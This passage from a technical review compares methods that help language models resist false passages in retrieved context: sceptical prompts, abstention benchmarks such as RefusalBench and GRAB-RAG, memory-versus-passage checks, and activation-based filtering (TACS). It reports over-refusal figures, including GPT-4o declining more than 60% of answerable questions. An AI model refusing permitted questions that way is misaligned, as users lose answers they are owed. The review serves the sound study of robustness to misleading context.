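| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92 | 49 | 87 | 18 | 90 | 96 |

The sceptical prompt more than doubled GPT-4's score on false passages but lowered GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5 also lost 12 points on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two articles. Su and colleagues conclude that scepticism helps only models that reason well enough to use it. Lack of knowledge can't fully explain GPT-3.5's results, since it answered 91% of the Natural Questions items without a passage.

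The sceptical prompt improved GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by similar amounts, but GPT-4 improved mostly because it followed the false passage less often, and Claude mostly because it answered questions on which it had abstained. When given a false passage and the neutral prompt, GPT-4 chose the false answer on 53% of questions, and the sceptical prompt reduced this to 21%. With the neutral prompt, Claude chose the false answer on only about 16% of questions and said "I don't know" on 35%. The sceptical prompt reduced these to 12% and 1%.

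These gains are probably larger than the same warning would produce on ordinary questions. With only two candidate answers, a model that rejects the passage's answer can find the right one by elimination. A question typed into a search assistant comes with no candidates, so the model would have to recall the answer.

The sceptical prompt also helped GPT-4 when false passages were mixed with ordinary ones. Su and colleagues added five false passages per question to the Natural Questions collection and gave the models the top ten search results. Across five retrievers, the prompt raised GPT-4's F1 score by 14 to 25 points and changed GPT-3.5's by no more than about three points in either direction. In the single-passage test, though, every model did worse with a false passage and a sceptical prompt than with no passage.

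### What a warning costs when the passage is true

Neither of the two studies of simple warnings measured whether the warnings also made models distrust accurate documents. Han and colleagues showed their models only false documents, and Pan and colleagues did not test their warning on the clean collection. GPT-4o's susceptibility rate could therefore have fallen because the model got better at spotting false documents or because it began to discount every document.

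Su and colleagues did test true passages. Across six models and three datasets, the sceptical prompt lowered scores on these passages by at most three points and raised some. On Natural Questions, it lowered GPT-4's score by 2 points with true passages and raised it by 46 with false ones. At those rates, the sceptical prompt gives more right answers overall when more than about 4% of passages are false.

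That estimate leaves out correct passages that contradict the model's memory, where a warning should do the most harm. The models could answer 80% to 94% of the Natural Questions items from memory, so a true passage usually matched an answer they could already give. In the Twitter case, a model allowed to overrule its context might reject the correct passage.

Claude's results on HotpotQA come closest to testing this. It answered 66% of those questions correctly without a passage and 91% with a true passage and the sceptical prompt, so the warning did not stop it from learning from the text. But Claude had said "I don't know" to almost all of the questions it missed without a passage. It gave a wrong answer from memory on only about 2%. The results show that a warned model can use a passage to answer questions it couldn't answer from memory, but they provide little evidence about whether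 it will give up an outdated answer.

The harm from telling a model to doubt the passage also depends on how the prompt lets it respond. Lai and Huang's Verify prompt often made models decline even when the passage was true. Su and colleagues' sceptical prompt instead reduced abstention. When GPT-4 read a related passage that often lacked the answer to a HotpotQA question, its abstentions fell from 33% to 8%, and about 92% of the answers it gave were still correct. A model told to doubt the passage can answer from memory under one prompt and decline under the other, so results for one prompt don't apply to the other.

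### Declining when the text is visibly flawed

Abstention is the better response when a model's memory is no more reliable than the passage. But models find it hard to decline the right questions. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, had language models introduce a flaw into questions that came with sound contexts. The flaws are of six kinds:

- The wording is ambiguous.
- The context contradicts itself, for example by giving a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million.
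- A necessary fact is missing.
- The question assumes something that the context rules out, such as a "Mars division" that doesn't exist.
- The context has the wrong level of detail.
- The question asks for an opinion or prediction that the facts can't settle.

Each flaw comes in three strengths. The mildest versions remain answerable, which shows whether a model declines too readily.

On questions with a single document, the best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, declined correctly 73.0% of the time. With several documents, it declined correctly 36.1% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did best at 47.4%. A refusal counted as correct only if the model named the right kind of flaw, so models recognised that something was wrong more often than these figures suggest. GPT-4o, for instance, missed only 4.3% of the single-document questions it should have declined, but it also refused more than 60% of those it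 should have answered. Muhamed and colleagues found that neither larger models nor extended reasoning did better.

A careful reader could find most of these flaws by comparing the question with the text. None of the six involves a single, consistent passage that answers the question but is false.

### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, built a benchmark called GRAB-RAG to compare missing evidence with false evidence on the same questions. It uses 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA. Every context has five passages, and there are four kinds of context:

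- A supportive context contains only passages with the evidence for the right answer. Each question has just one or two of these, so they repeat to fill the five places.
- A degraded context has evidence in three places and distractors in the other two. A distractor is a passage that the search ranked highly but that doesn't contain the answer.
- A missing context has five distractors.
- A misleading context has four distractors and one evidence passage in which a wrong answer replaces the right one.

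The model should answer in the first two conditions and abstain in the last two. If the context is misleading, any answer counts as a failure, even if the model recalls the correct one.

In one misleading passage, the sportscaster Jaime Jarrín takes office as president of India on 25 July 2017, in place of Ram Nath Kovind. Software made the substitutions, choosing replacements of the same type and shifting dates and numbers. It found clean substitutions for only 202 of the Natural Questions items and 330 of the HotpotQA items. Setiawan read 200 of these and judged 13% broken, including one in which the Republic of Indonesia's opponent is Samuel Adams Brewery. Excluding the broken passages slightly raised the failure rate in the checked sample, so they don't explain the result.

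The tests used Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, all compressed to run on one consumer graphics card. Setiawan compared five policies:

1. The first has no abstention rule, although the required reply format allows the model to choose "abstain".
2. The second adds an explicit rule to abstain if the context does not contain enough information.
3. The third asks the model to reason step by step about whether the context is sufficient before it decides.
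4. The fourth applies the explicit rule, then compares the result with the model's closed-book answer and abstains if the two conflict.
5. The fifth also starts with the explicit rule, but uses a separate entailment model, which judges whether one text supports or contradicts another, to compare the passages with the closed-book answer.

The table shows the percentage of questions answered, averaged over the three models and two datasets. A good policy scores low in the first column and high in the other two.

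| Policy | Misleading context | Supportive context | Degraded context |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 58.2 | 91.7 | 91.4 |
| Explicit rule | 41.6 | 79.3 | 79.0 |
| Reasoning first | 37.8 | 78.5 | 76.0 |
| Closed-book check | 13.3 | 33.4 | 32.9 |
| Entailment check | 14.0 | 54.7 | 41.3 |

When the evidence was missing, which is the case the explicit rule describes, no model given the rule answered more than 1% of the same questions on either dataset. Adding one false passage raised the average share answered to 41.6%. Of those answers, 63% repeated the false passage's answer and only 3% were correct.

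Without a passage, the models answered only 12.0% of these questions correctly, so they were mostly not abandoning answers they knew. For most questions, both the model's memory and the passage are wrong. GRAB-RAG therefore tests whether a model can recognise an unreliable passage about something it doesn't know, which is harder than defending a remembered fact.

The average also combines very different results across the datasets. With the explicit rule, the models answered 62.9% of misleading contexts on Natural Questions but 20.3% on HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests that a swapped name is easier to detect in HotpotQA because it breaks the chain of facts in the question. A simpler possible explanation is that the models often abstained because half of the evidence was missing. A HotpotQA question needs two evidence passages, but its misleading context contains only one, in altered form, and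 four distractors. If so, the Natural Questions figure better reflects how models respond when a false passage contains everything needed to answer.

With supportive contexts, the explicit rule also turned 378 answers into abstentions, and 173 of those answers had been correct. The rule mostly made Phi-4-mini more cautious in general, rather than better at telling misleading contexts from supportive ones. On Natural Questions, it lowered Phi's answer rate by 38.6 points with misleading contexts and by 32.8 points with supportive ones.

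The reply format prevents a fair test of whether reasoning first helps. For every policy, the software forces the model to write its decision first, then its answer and a confidence figure, and its reasoning last, so the model can't use written reasoning to decide whether to answer or abstain. The small fall from 41.6% to 37.8% when the prompt asks for reasoning first therefore shows the effect of a more cautious request, and is weak evidence about whether reasoning would help.

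### Enough information and correct information

Setiawan attributes the failure to the abstention rule, which tells the model to check whether the passage contains enough information, not whether it is correct. The model can check for enough information by comparing the passage with the question. The sentence about Jaime Jarrín passes because it names a person, an office and a date, which is all the model needs to say who is president of India. To check whether the sentence is correct, the model needs information from elsewhere, such as its own memory or another source.

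The rule was to abstain "if the context does not contain enough information". The context did contain enough, so a model that answers "Jaime Jarrín" has followed the rule as worded. It is still reasonable to count the answer as a failure, because the user would receive false information, but the instruction is at least partly at fault.

All three prompt-only policies also tell the model to answer using "ONLY the provided context", which, taken literally, rules out checking the passage against memory. Setiawan did not test the abstention rule without this restriction, so the study can't show how much of the 41.6% is due to the restriction. None of the policies warned that the passage might be false or allowed the model to reject it, unlike the sceptical prompt of Su and colleagues. The experiment tested only prompts about whether the context is sufficient, so it doesn't establish the broader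 conclusion that prompting alone can't solve the problem.

A warning might not have helped these three models much, because they knew few of the answers and the earlier warnings did little or nothing for most small models. Setiawan tested no model above 8 billion parameters, so GRAB-RAG's effect on large models is unknown. The closest evidence is discouraging, since even GPT-5.1 adopted most of the planted answers under Lai and Huang's Verify prompt. But that prompt also gave the passage priority, which works against checking it.

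### The price of checking against memory

The last two GRAB-RAG policies get outside information by asking the model the same question without any passages. One of these, the closed-book check, keeps the passage's answer if the model abstains without the passages or reports less than 50% confidence. Otherwise, it abstains unless the words of the two answers largely match. This reduced the share of misleading contexts that the model answered to 13.3%, but it also reduced the share of supportive contexts answered from 79.3% to 33.4%.

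The cause is the models' poor memory. If a model recalls the wrong name and a true passage gives the right one, the check detects a conflict and discards the right answer. The check discarded an average of 49.8% of the answers that the models had gotten right from supportive contexts under the explicit rule, and 74.7% for Qwen on Natural Questions. The check does nothing when a model gives no closed-book answer. Phi abstained on 95% of HotpotQA questions without a passage, and its answer rate on misleading contexts barely changed, from 13.6% to 13.0%.

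Lowering the required overlap between the two answers from 0.8 to 0.2, where 1 means identical wording, didn't fix Setiawan's method. The models then answered 46.3% of supportive contexts and 16.9% of misleading ones. Most of the conflicts were between quite different answers rather than different spellings of the same one.

The entailment check applies the same confidence test, then treats the closed-book answer as a claim and abstains if any of the five passages contradicts it. With this check, the system answered more often on supportive contexts (54.7%) and almost as often on misleading ones (14.0%). On degraded contexts the answer rate fell to 41.3%, perhaps because the entailment model treats some distractors as contradictions. The method also fails when the model's memory contains the same error as the passage, because the check then finds no contradiction.

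To measure how much of the loss came from the model's memory, Setiawan replaced the closed-book answer in the entailment check with the right answer. A deployed system couldn't do this, because if it had the right answer it wouldn't need the passage. For Llama on Natural Questions, the share of correct answers lost on supportive contexts dropped from 30.5% to 1.1%, while answers to misleading contexts stayed at about 7%. On degraded contexts, the loss fell only from 63.9% to 58.3%. So when the evidence was clean, nearly all of the loss came from checking passages against wrong closed-book answers.

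## Weighing the passage against the model's own answer

GRAB-RAG's closed-book checks made a system abstain whenever its memory contradicted the passage, which cost it many right answers. A system can instead choose between the two answers, if it has some way to tell which is more likely to be right. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model the question without a passage and record its answer.
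2. Ask again with the passage and record the answer that the passage supports.
3. Estimate the model's confidence in each answer, for instance from the probability it gave to the answer's tokens.
4. If the answers differ, choose one, either by a fixed rule or by letting the model reason about the disagreement.

A simple rule is to keep the closed-book answer when the model's confidence in it is above 0.5, and otherwise to use the passage's answer. The table applies this rule to two questions, with invented confidence figures. The first question and its false passage come from Huang and colleagues' tests. The second is the Twitter case, set when Musk was CEO.

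| Question | Answer from memory | Confidence | Answer from passage | Rule's choice | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Daley was mayor of which city for 21 years? | Chicago | 0.9 | Philadelphia | Chicago | Chicago |
| Who is the CEO of Twitter? | Jack Dorsey | 0.9 | Elon Musk | Jack Dorsey | Elon Musk |

The rule correctly rejects a falsehood in the first row, but it also rejects a correction in the second. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would fix the Twitter answer but make the Chicago one wrong. The model's confidence reflects how firmly it learned an answer, and the claim that Dorsey ran Twitter may have appeared in its training data as often as the claim that Daley ran Chicago. Its confidence in the passage's answer doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because it can extract "Philadelphia" from one passage as easily as "Elon Musk" from the other.

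### Fixed rules and the model's own reasoning

Huang and colleagues compared fixed rules with methods that leave the choice to the model. One rule sets a threshold on the probability of the closed-book answer, as in the table, and another on the probability of the passage's answer. A third rule, from *ClashEval*, picks whichever answer has the higher average token probability. Two more rules rely on asking the model directly whether its own answer, or the passage, is correct.

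Self-guided confidence reasoning has a short form and a long form. The short form takes one call, in which the prompt warns that the passage may be wrong and asks only for an answer. The passage comes after the question because pilot tests showed that this order makes models rely more on memory. The long form takes three calls. The model answers from memory in the first and from the passage in the second. In the third, it explains how it knows its answer from memory, checks the passage against the facts in that explanation, and chooses between the two answers.

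The test questions came from six datasets, including RedditQA, ClashEval and FreshQA. The answers to FreshQA's questions change at different rates. The table shows each method's average situated faithfulness score (SF) and the upper limit set by closed-book accuracy.

| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every passage | 70.8 | 59.0 | 47.4 |
| Ordinary prompt with the passage | 53.9 | 51.7 | 51.0 |
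| Best fixed rule | 74.3 | 66.9 | 58.7 |
| Best self-guided prompt | 78.1 | 69.5 | 55.7 |
| Ceiling | 85.4 | 79.5 | 73.7 |

Both GPT-4o models would have scored higher by ignoring every passage than they did with an ordinary prompt. However, half of the passages in this test are false, far more than most searches would return. The first row is the fairer baseline, and the best self-guided prompt gained about half of the points available between that row and the ceiling for both models.

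The threshold on the closed-book answer was the best fixed rule for all three models. The same kind of threshold on the passage's answer scored only 62.1 for GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues conclude that models judge their own knowledge better than they judge a passage. That makes sense because the probability of the passage's answer mostly reflects how clearly the passage states it.

Llama did worse with self-guided reasoning than with the rule. On the Daley question, it correctly wrote that Richard J. Daley was mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976. It then wrote that it had no information about him as mayor of any other city, described the passage as detailed, and answered "Philadelphia". It failed to infer that his 21 years in Chicago already answered the question.

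Training improved this. When Llama's closed-book answer was wrong, Huang and colleagues gave it a true passage and asked it to argue that the passage was right. They then told it the passage was wrong and asked it to argue for that instead. When its closed-book answer was right, they collected arguments in the same way for keeping it and for abandoning it. They used direct preference optimisation, the training method behind Context-DPO, to teach Llama to prefer the sound arguments. This raised the long form's average score from 53.5 to 62.4, and scores on the two datasets left out of training rose by an average of 5.9 points. Arguments written by GPT-4o worked slightly less well than Llama's own, probably because they relied on facts Llama had not learned.

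Rules have a different weakness, because good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful threshold. Confidence scores are well calibrated if about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right, for example. A model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Huang and colleagues also found that the best threshold varies between datasets. Tuning it for each dataset raised Llama's score from 58.7 to 60.6, but this required a sample of questions with known answers, half of them paired with false passages, and developers seldom know what share of passages will be false in use.

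### Writing out what the model remembers

Comparing two short answers leaves out most of what the model knows. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, have the model write its knowledge out as an additional passage. The input is a question and a set of retrieved passages, ten for each question in their main tests. The method normally takes two calls:

1. The model writes a passage from memory, or replies that it doesn't know.
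2. The model receives all the passages, each labelled as its own memory or as external. It groups those that agree, separates those that conflict and drops irrelevant ones. It then proposes an answer for each group with a confidence score, and outputs the best-supported answer.

An optional extra round of grouping adds one model call. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) lists the factors in the model's final choice: the type of source, confirmation across sources, frequency, thoroughness and the model's own confidence.

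When asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*, the model answered from memory that Zachary Levi does. Four retrieved passages gave the correct answer, Jason Lee, while one external passage appeared to support Levi. The model gave Lee 95% confidence and Levi 25%, and answered "Jason Lee". The four passages corrected the model's error, whereas a threshold on its closed-book answer might have preserved it.

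Wang and colleagues tested Astute RAG on 1,042 questions with real Google results, and marked the replies against the true answers. About 70% of the passages did not contain the right answer. On 19.2% of the questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered correctly from memory or with the passages, but not both. Memory gave the right answer in 47.4% of these conflicts and the passages in 52.6%, so always trusting the same source would be right only about half the time. Astute RAG chose the right answer in about 80% of them.

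Across all the questions, Claude's accuracy was 54.5% without retrieval, 55.5% with ordinary retrieval and 61.7% with Astute RAG. The benefit was smaller for Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, which scored 51.3% with Astute RAG and 51.2% with a simpler method that switches between answering with and without retrieval. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Astute RAG depends on a model that follows instructions and reasons well.

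### Comparing facts in order to follow the passage

Other methods break memory or passages into separate facts, but their aim is different. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulRAG*, use the model's own facts to find the parts of the context that matter. The input is a question and its context, and the method has five steps:

1. The model lists the kinds of knowledge that the question requires.
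2. It writes a short text from memory that covers them.
3. It breaks this text into separate facts.
4. A smaller model turns the facts and chunks of the context into vectors, and the software keeps the chunks most similar to the facts.
5. The model answers from these chunks, judges whether the answer is reliable and complete, adds material from the full context if needed, and reasons its way to a final answer.

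The four prompts imply at least four calls to the main model. Step 4 finds text on the same subject but doesn't detect contradictions, so a sentence naming Dorsey as CEO and one naming Musk would probably count as similar. Any judgement about which is true has to be made in step 5.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about a planet that rotates faster after a meteorite impact. In reality, its days would become shorter, but the passage describes an invented planet, Tranus-4, whose gravity supposedly grew stronger. Llama 3.1 8B listed some facts about angular momentum, matched them to the passage, reported no conflicting information and answered that gravity will become stronger. The question comes from FaithEval, which counts this answer as correct.

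FaithfulRAG's main results come from altered versions of SQuAD and MuSiQue, two sets of questions about supplied texts. The passages had wrong names in place of the right ones, and the wrong names counted as correct answers. With Llama 3.1 8B, FaithfulRAG raised accuracy from 69.5% to 86.3% on SQuAD and from 67.8% to 79.9% on MuSiQue, while Zhou and colleagues' combined prompt reached 73.4% and 70.3%. These scores show that FaithfulRAG is a strong method for making a model follow a passage, but not that it resists a false one. It also stayed accurate on unaltered passages, scoring 96.6% on SQuAD compared with 95.2% for the ordinary prompt.

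*TruthfulRAG* (Liu, Shang and Zhang, 2026) compares facts using a knowledge graph, a network in which each link states a relation between two things. Given a question and retrieved text, the model first turns the text into triples such as (Elon Musk, CEO of, Twitter), which form the graph. The software then finds entities and relations that match the question and collects paths of up to two links from the matching entities. It ranks the paths by how many of the matching entities and relations they contain and keeps the top ten.

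The next step measures how each path affects the model's uncertainty. For an answer of L tokens, the entropy is

H = −(1/L) Σ_t Σ_i p(t,i) log₂ p(t,i)

where p(t,i) is the probability of the i-th candidate for token t. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of every token and rises as the probability spreads over more candidates. The software subtracts the entropy of the closed-book answer from the entropy of the answer given with a path:

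ΔH = H(with path) − H(without)

It keeps the path if ΔH exceeds a threshold, which is 1 for GPT-4o mini. The model then writes the final answer from the question and the remaining paths.

Suppose a model without a passage gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.99 and one other city 0.01, treating each name as a single token. The entropy is about 0.08. Adding a path from the false passage changes the probabilities to 0.4 for "Chicago", 0.4 for "Philadelphia" and 0.2 for a third city, which raises the entropy to about 1.52. ΔH is 1.44, so the software keeps the false path and the model answers from it. With the same probabilities for "Dorsey" and "Musk", the software would keep the true path. The filter selects facts that make the model less certain of its remembered answer, whether the memory or the passage is right. This is nearly the reverse of a filter that hides what the model appears to represent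 as false.

The test can also discard a good correction, because entropy measures how widely the probability is spread, not which answer is most likely. If a path moves the model from 99% probability on Dorsey to 99% on Musk, ΔH is zero.

With ten paths, TruthfulRAG needs one closed-book call, ten calls to test the paths and one for the final answer, plus calls to extract triples from each piece of text. It also needs the model's token probabilities. With GPT-4o mini, TruthfulRAG averaged 78.8% over four datasets, compared with 76.5% for FaithfulRAG and 68.6% for ordinary retrieval. With Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, its lead over FaithfulRAG was less than one percentage point.

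The datasets include the same altered versions of SQuAD and MuSiQue. GPT-4o mini's closed-book accuracy was 11.2% on the altered SQuAD and 68.7% on the unaltered one, a gap that makes sense only if the answers counted as correct were changed along with the passages. TruthfulRAG raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 67.3% to 85.0% on RealTime QA, the set of news questions, and this is the clearest evidence that it can help users who want the truth. But the gain may come only from following the passage more often, which usually helps with recent news.

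The names of these methods are therefore misleading. Huang and colleagues' "situated faithfulness" rewards true answers even when the passage is false, so it measures truthfulness. TruthfulRAG, like FaithfulRAG, is mainly a method for context-faithfulness. Liu and colleagues justify the name TruthfulRAG by assuming that the external information is accurate and the model's memory needs correcting.

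### Giving the model a conflict signal

A system can also turn the comparison into numbers and let the model learn how to use them. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, do this with a method called TCR, short for transparent conflict resolution. The input is a question and a passage, from which TCR computes three numbers:

- Semantic similarity measures whether the two texts concern the same subject. It comes from an encoder, a network that turns text into a vector, trained to place a statement near both its paraphrases and its contradictions.
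- Factual consistency comes from a second encoder, trained to place a statement near its paraphrases but far from its contradictions.
- Self-answerability estimates whether the model can answer the question from memory.

A small trained network converts these numbers into vectors, which the software places before the prompt along with 20 other trained vectors. The model then generates an ordinary answer in a single call, at 94% of its normal speed. The developer must train these parts in advance and have access to the model's inputs, so TCR doesn't suit a model available only as an online service.

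It is unclear what the second number measures when the system is in use. The encoders were trained on pairs of statements, but TCR applies them to a question and a passage. The question "Who is the CEO of Twitter?" does not state who holds the job, so a passage that names the wrong person does not contradict it.

On Natural Questions with only Google's top result as context, Llama 3 8B scored 54.8% with TCR and 51.2% with Astute RAG. Qwen3 8B scored 53.7% and 49.7%, respectively. TCR's gains are modest, and Astute RAG's designers expected their method to work less well on weaker models.

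The claim that TCR protects models from false passages is harder to accept. According to the abstract, TCR cut the rate at which misleading context overrides the model by 29.3 percentage points. But in the detailed results for Llama 3 8B on one dataset, the rate is 61.9% with TCR and 19.5% with a plain prompt, and lower is labeled as better. Either the label is wrong or TCR made the problem much worse. Until Ye and colleagues resolve this, the paper can't support a conclusion about whether TCR helps models resist false passages.

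### The limits of memory as a referee

If neither the passage nor the model's memory contains the right answer, weighing one against the other can't produce it. GPT-4o mini could answer 53.0% of the FreshQA questions closed-book, and it answered 47.0% correctly when it was given false passages and reasoned in writing. Better judgement could therefore add only about six points, and any further gain would require more knowledge. Using several passages can sometimes supply that knowledge. Wang and colleagues found that Astute RAG answered some questions that the model missed both from memory and with ordinary retrieval, apparently by combining partly correct information.

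Like GRAB-RAG's checks, this comparison misses errors that appear in both the model's memory and the passage. In the *Alvin and the Chipmunks* example, the model's memory and an external passage both supported the wrong actor, and only the other passages exposed the mistake. If the search had returned only that passage, its agreement with the model's memory would have looked like confirmation. Such errors may not be rare, since models and search engines both draw heavily on the web.

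A true passage with news in it can look exactly like a false one. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o mini's written reasoning lowered its accuracy with true passages on all six datasets, and the largest loss was on FreshQA:

| GPT-4o mini | True passage, ordinary prompt | True passage, written reasoning | False passage, ordinary prompt | False passage, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
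| FreshQA | 96.3 | 82.7 | 2.3 | 47.0 |
| RedditQA | 96.0 | 92.0 | 12.5 | 73.9 |

At these rates, the written reasoning raises overall accuracy only if more than about 23% of passages are false on FreshQA, or about 6% on RedditQA. This difference is consistent with outdated memory, but that may not explain the whole loss on FreshQA, which also contains facts that don't change. The short warning lowered accuracy on FreshQA by only 2.6 points with true passages, and accuracy with false passages was 26.3%.

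Higher confidence doesn't prevent a model from keeping an outdated answer. Ye and colleagues found that models with a self-answerability below 0.3 switched from their own answer to the passage's in about 42% of cases, while those above 0.7 did so in only 4%. They suggest trusting the model's memory when its score is above 0.7. A model that had firmly learned about Dorsey would probably score above 0.7 and keep the outdated answer.

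Asking the model to state its confidence worked no better than reading its probabilities in Huang and colleagues' tests. Asking GPT-4o whether its closed-book answer was correct gave an average score of 72.6, compared with 74.3 for the probability threshold. For Llama, the scores were 54.1 and 58.7. Wang and colleagues report that a language model judged 95.0% of Astute RAG's confidence scores appropriate. But the judge checked only whether each score fitted the evidence that Astute RAG had grouped together, so a well-supported falsehood could pass. Removing the labels that identify memory and external sources lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy only from 59.2% to 58.6%, or about six questions.

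A passage's date could provide information that the model's confidence doesn't. If a passage about a changing fact is newer than the model's training data, its disagreement with the model's memory is weak evidence that it is false. The date matters much less for a static fact. None of these methods uses the date as a separate signal, so their results don't show how much it would help. Using it would require the end date of the model's training data, a way to identify which facts change, and a reliable date for the passage, since anyone can put a recent date on a false page.

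## Truth-aware context selection

Truth-aware context selection (TACS), a method by Yu and colleagues, uses a model's internal activations, whereas the methods that weigh a passage against the model's memory use its written answers and the probabilities it assigns them. TACS doesn't need a closed-book answer for comparison, and it can keep one sentence of a passage while hiding the next.

### Activations and the attention mask

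A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activations, and passes them to the next layer. Llama 2-Chat 7B, a 2023 Meta model that Yu and colleagues used in most of their tests, has 32 layers, each with 4,096 activations per token.

Layers also move information between tokens, in a step called attention. Let s(i, j) be the model's raw score for how relevant token j is to token i. The share of its attention that token i gives to token j is

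a(i, j) = m(j) · exp(s(i, j)) / Σ_k m(k) · exp(s(i, k))

where k runs over token i and every token before it. The factor m(j) comes from the attention mask. It is normally 1, and setting it to 0 stops later tokens from drawing on token j. Suppose three tokens would receive 50%, 30% and 20% of the attention. If the software masks the first, the other two receive 60% and 40%. The masked words stay in the prompt but can no longer influence the answer.

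### Training the classifiers

To decide which tokens to mask, Yu and colleagues train classifiers on statements labelled true or false. Their main source is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about popular misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers. TruthfulQA normally tests what a model can answer without any context, as *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) points out, so Yu and colleagues turned these answers into contexts. For example, before a question about how porcupines attack, the model might read the false claim that they fire out their quills or the true claim that they swing their tails into predators.

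As the model processes a statement, the software records the activations X(t, l) of token t in layer l. A separate support vector machine (SVM) for each layer then learns to tell true statements from false ones. An SVM treats each list of activations as a point and finds the boundary that separates the two groups by the widest margin. It labels a new point 1 (true) or 0 (false) depending on its side of the boundary. Training all the SVMs on TruthfulQA takes about two minutes. Yu and colleagues train on half of the questions and test on the other half, then swap the halves.

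TACS has a sentence version and a token version. The sentence version trains its classifiers on the average activations of all the tokens in a statement. The token version trains them on one randomly chosen token from each statement and gives that token the label of the whole statement, so "porcupines" is labeled false whenever it comes from a false statement. At best, the token classifiers learn whether the text up to a token looks like part of a false statement, but not which word is wrong.

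The SVMs for layers 11 to 16 were the most accurate, and their accuracy rose with the amount of training data. TACS uses the five layers whose SVMs do best on validation data. Averaging several SVMs worked better than using one, but adding too many brought no further benefit.

### From votes to a mask

When a new context arrives, TACS averages the five votes on each token:

Truth(t) = (1/5) Σ_l CLF_l(X(t, l))

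Here the sum runs over the five chosen layers, and CLF_l is the vote of the SVM for layer l. TACS then compares the score with a threshold θ:

m(t) = 1 if Truth(t) ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise

The sentence version applies the same formulas to a sentence's average activations, then keeps or hides the whole sentence. In both versions, the model must process the context twice, first to produce the activations and then, with the mask in place, to answer.

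The table applies the sentence version to three statements from the TruthfulQA tests, with invented votes.

| Sentence | Votes for "true" | Score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very few books are still banned in California. | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | keep | keep |
| James Joyce is banned in California. | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | hide | keep |
| A circle of salt can be used to control anyone inside the circle. | 0 of 5 | 0.0 | hide | hide |

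Yu and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5 for TruthfulQA and 0.2 for ConflictQA. At 0.5, TACS keeps a sentence only if a majority of the five SVMs vote for it. At 0.2, according to the formula in the paper, one vote is enough, so TACS hides a sentence only when all five SVMs vote against it. However, the notes to their released code describe only scores above the threshold as truthful, and under that rule one vote, a score of exactly 0.2, would not be enough.

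Scoring every token separately can produce a ragged mask that leaves the model with broken words and phrases. The token version therefore replaces each token's score with the average over seven tokens, starting with the token itself:

Truth₇(t) = (1/7) Σ_j Truth(t + j), for j = 0 to 6

Suppose a token scores 0.4 and the next six score 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The average of all seven is 0.6, so at a threshold of 0.5 TACS keeps a token it would otherwise hide. The window also helps when the false part of a sentence comes late. The activations at "James" can't reflect the word "banned", because each token draws only on earlier ones, but averaging over the window includes the scores of the words that follow. On TruthfulQA, accuracy was highest with a window of seven tokens.

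### Accuracy on TruthfulQA

All the models in these tests have about 7 billion parameters and are long out of date, so the scores are now useful mainly for comparing methods. In the main test, Llama 2-Chat chose between one correct and one incorrect answer. It was right 56.7% of the time with no information, 88.8% with true information and 10.3% with false information.

Yu and colleagues then gave the model either one item of information per question, which was true half the time, or two items, one true and one false. They compared TACS with other ways of selecting information and with inference-time intervention (ITI), which Kenneth Li and colleagues developed. ITI leaves the context unchanged and shifts some of the model's activations in a direction associated with truthful answers. The table gives Llama 2-Chat's accuracy in per cent.

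| What the model could use | One item | Two items |
|---|---|---|
| All the information | 49.1 | 53.7 |
| All the information, with ITI | 50.0 | 55.0 |
| No information | 56.8 | 54.9 |
| No information, with ITI | 57.1 | 55.4 |
| Each position kept with a 50% chance | 56.2 | 54.4 |
| Items the model called true when asked | 56.4 | 54.3 |
| Only the parts TACS would hide | 42.0 | 53.1 |
| TACS, token version | 62.5 | 59.4 |
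| TACS, sentence version | 60.6 | 56.2 |
| Only the true items | 72.5 | 61.0 |

With one item, the token version raised accuracy from 49.1% to 62.5%. Hiding everything would have raised it to 56.8%, so 7.7 of the 13.4 points gained came from discarding alone. Selection added the other 5.7 points, a little over a third of the 15.7 that perfect selection would have added over hiding everything. When Yu and colleagues reversed the selection and kept only the low-scoring parts, accuracy fell to 42.0%, so the scores carry some information about truth.

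Even perfect selection left more than a quarter of the answers wrong. Hiding a falsehood leaves the model with only its prior knowledge, which was enough to answer just 56.8% of the questions. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that TACS does not replace the false information it hides with correct information.

Asking the model to judge the information worked no better than discarding it all. Half of the 817 items were true, but Llama 2-Chat labelled only 85 true and 684 untrue, and gave no clear answer on the other 48. Filtering by its answers therefore hid nearly everything. Yu and colleagues conclude that a model's activations are a better guide to truth than its stated judgement, but they tested stated judgement on only one small, overcautious model.

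ITI hardly changed the results, probably because it leaves the false text where the model can still use it. Yu and colleagues write that ITI significantly improves truthfulness when there is no misleading information. In this test it raised accuracy only from 56.8% to 57.1%, which doesn't support that claim.

The scores for two items are harder to interpret. Perfect selection reaches 61.0%, which is surprisingly low because it leaves one true item on every question, and the model was right 88.8% of the time with true information. The paper doesn't explain this. Accuracy with no information should also be the same in both columns, but it differs by 1.9 points, so some of the smaller gains, such as the sentence version's lead of 1.3 points over hiding both items, may be noise.

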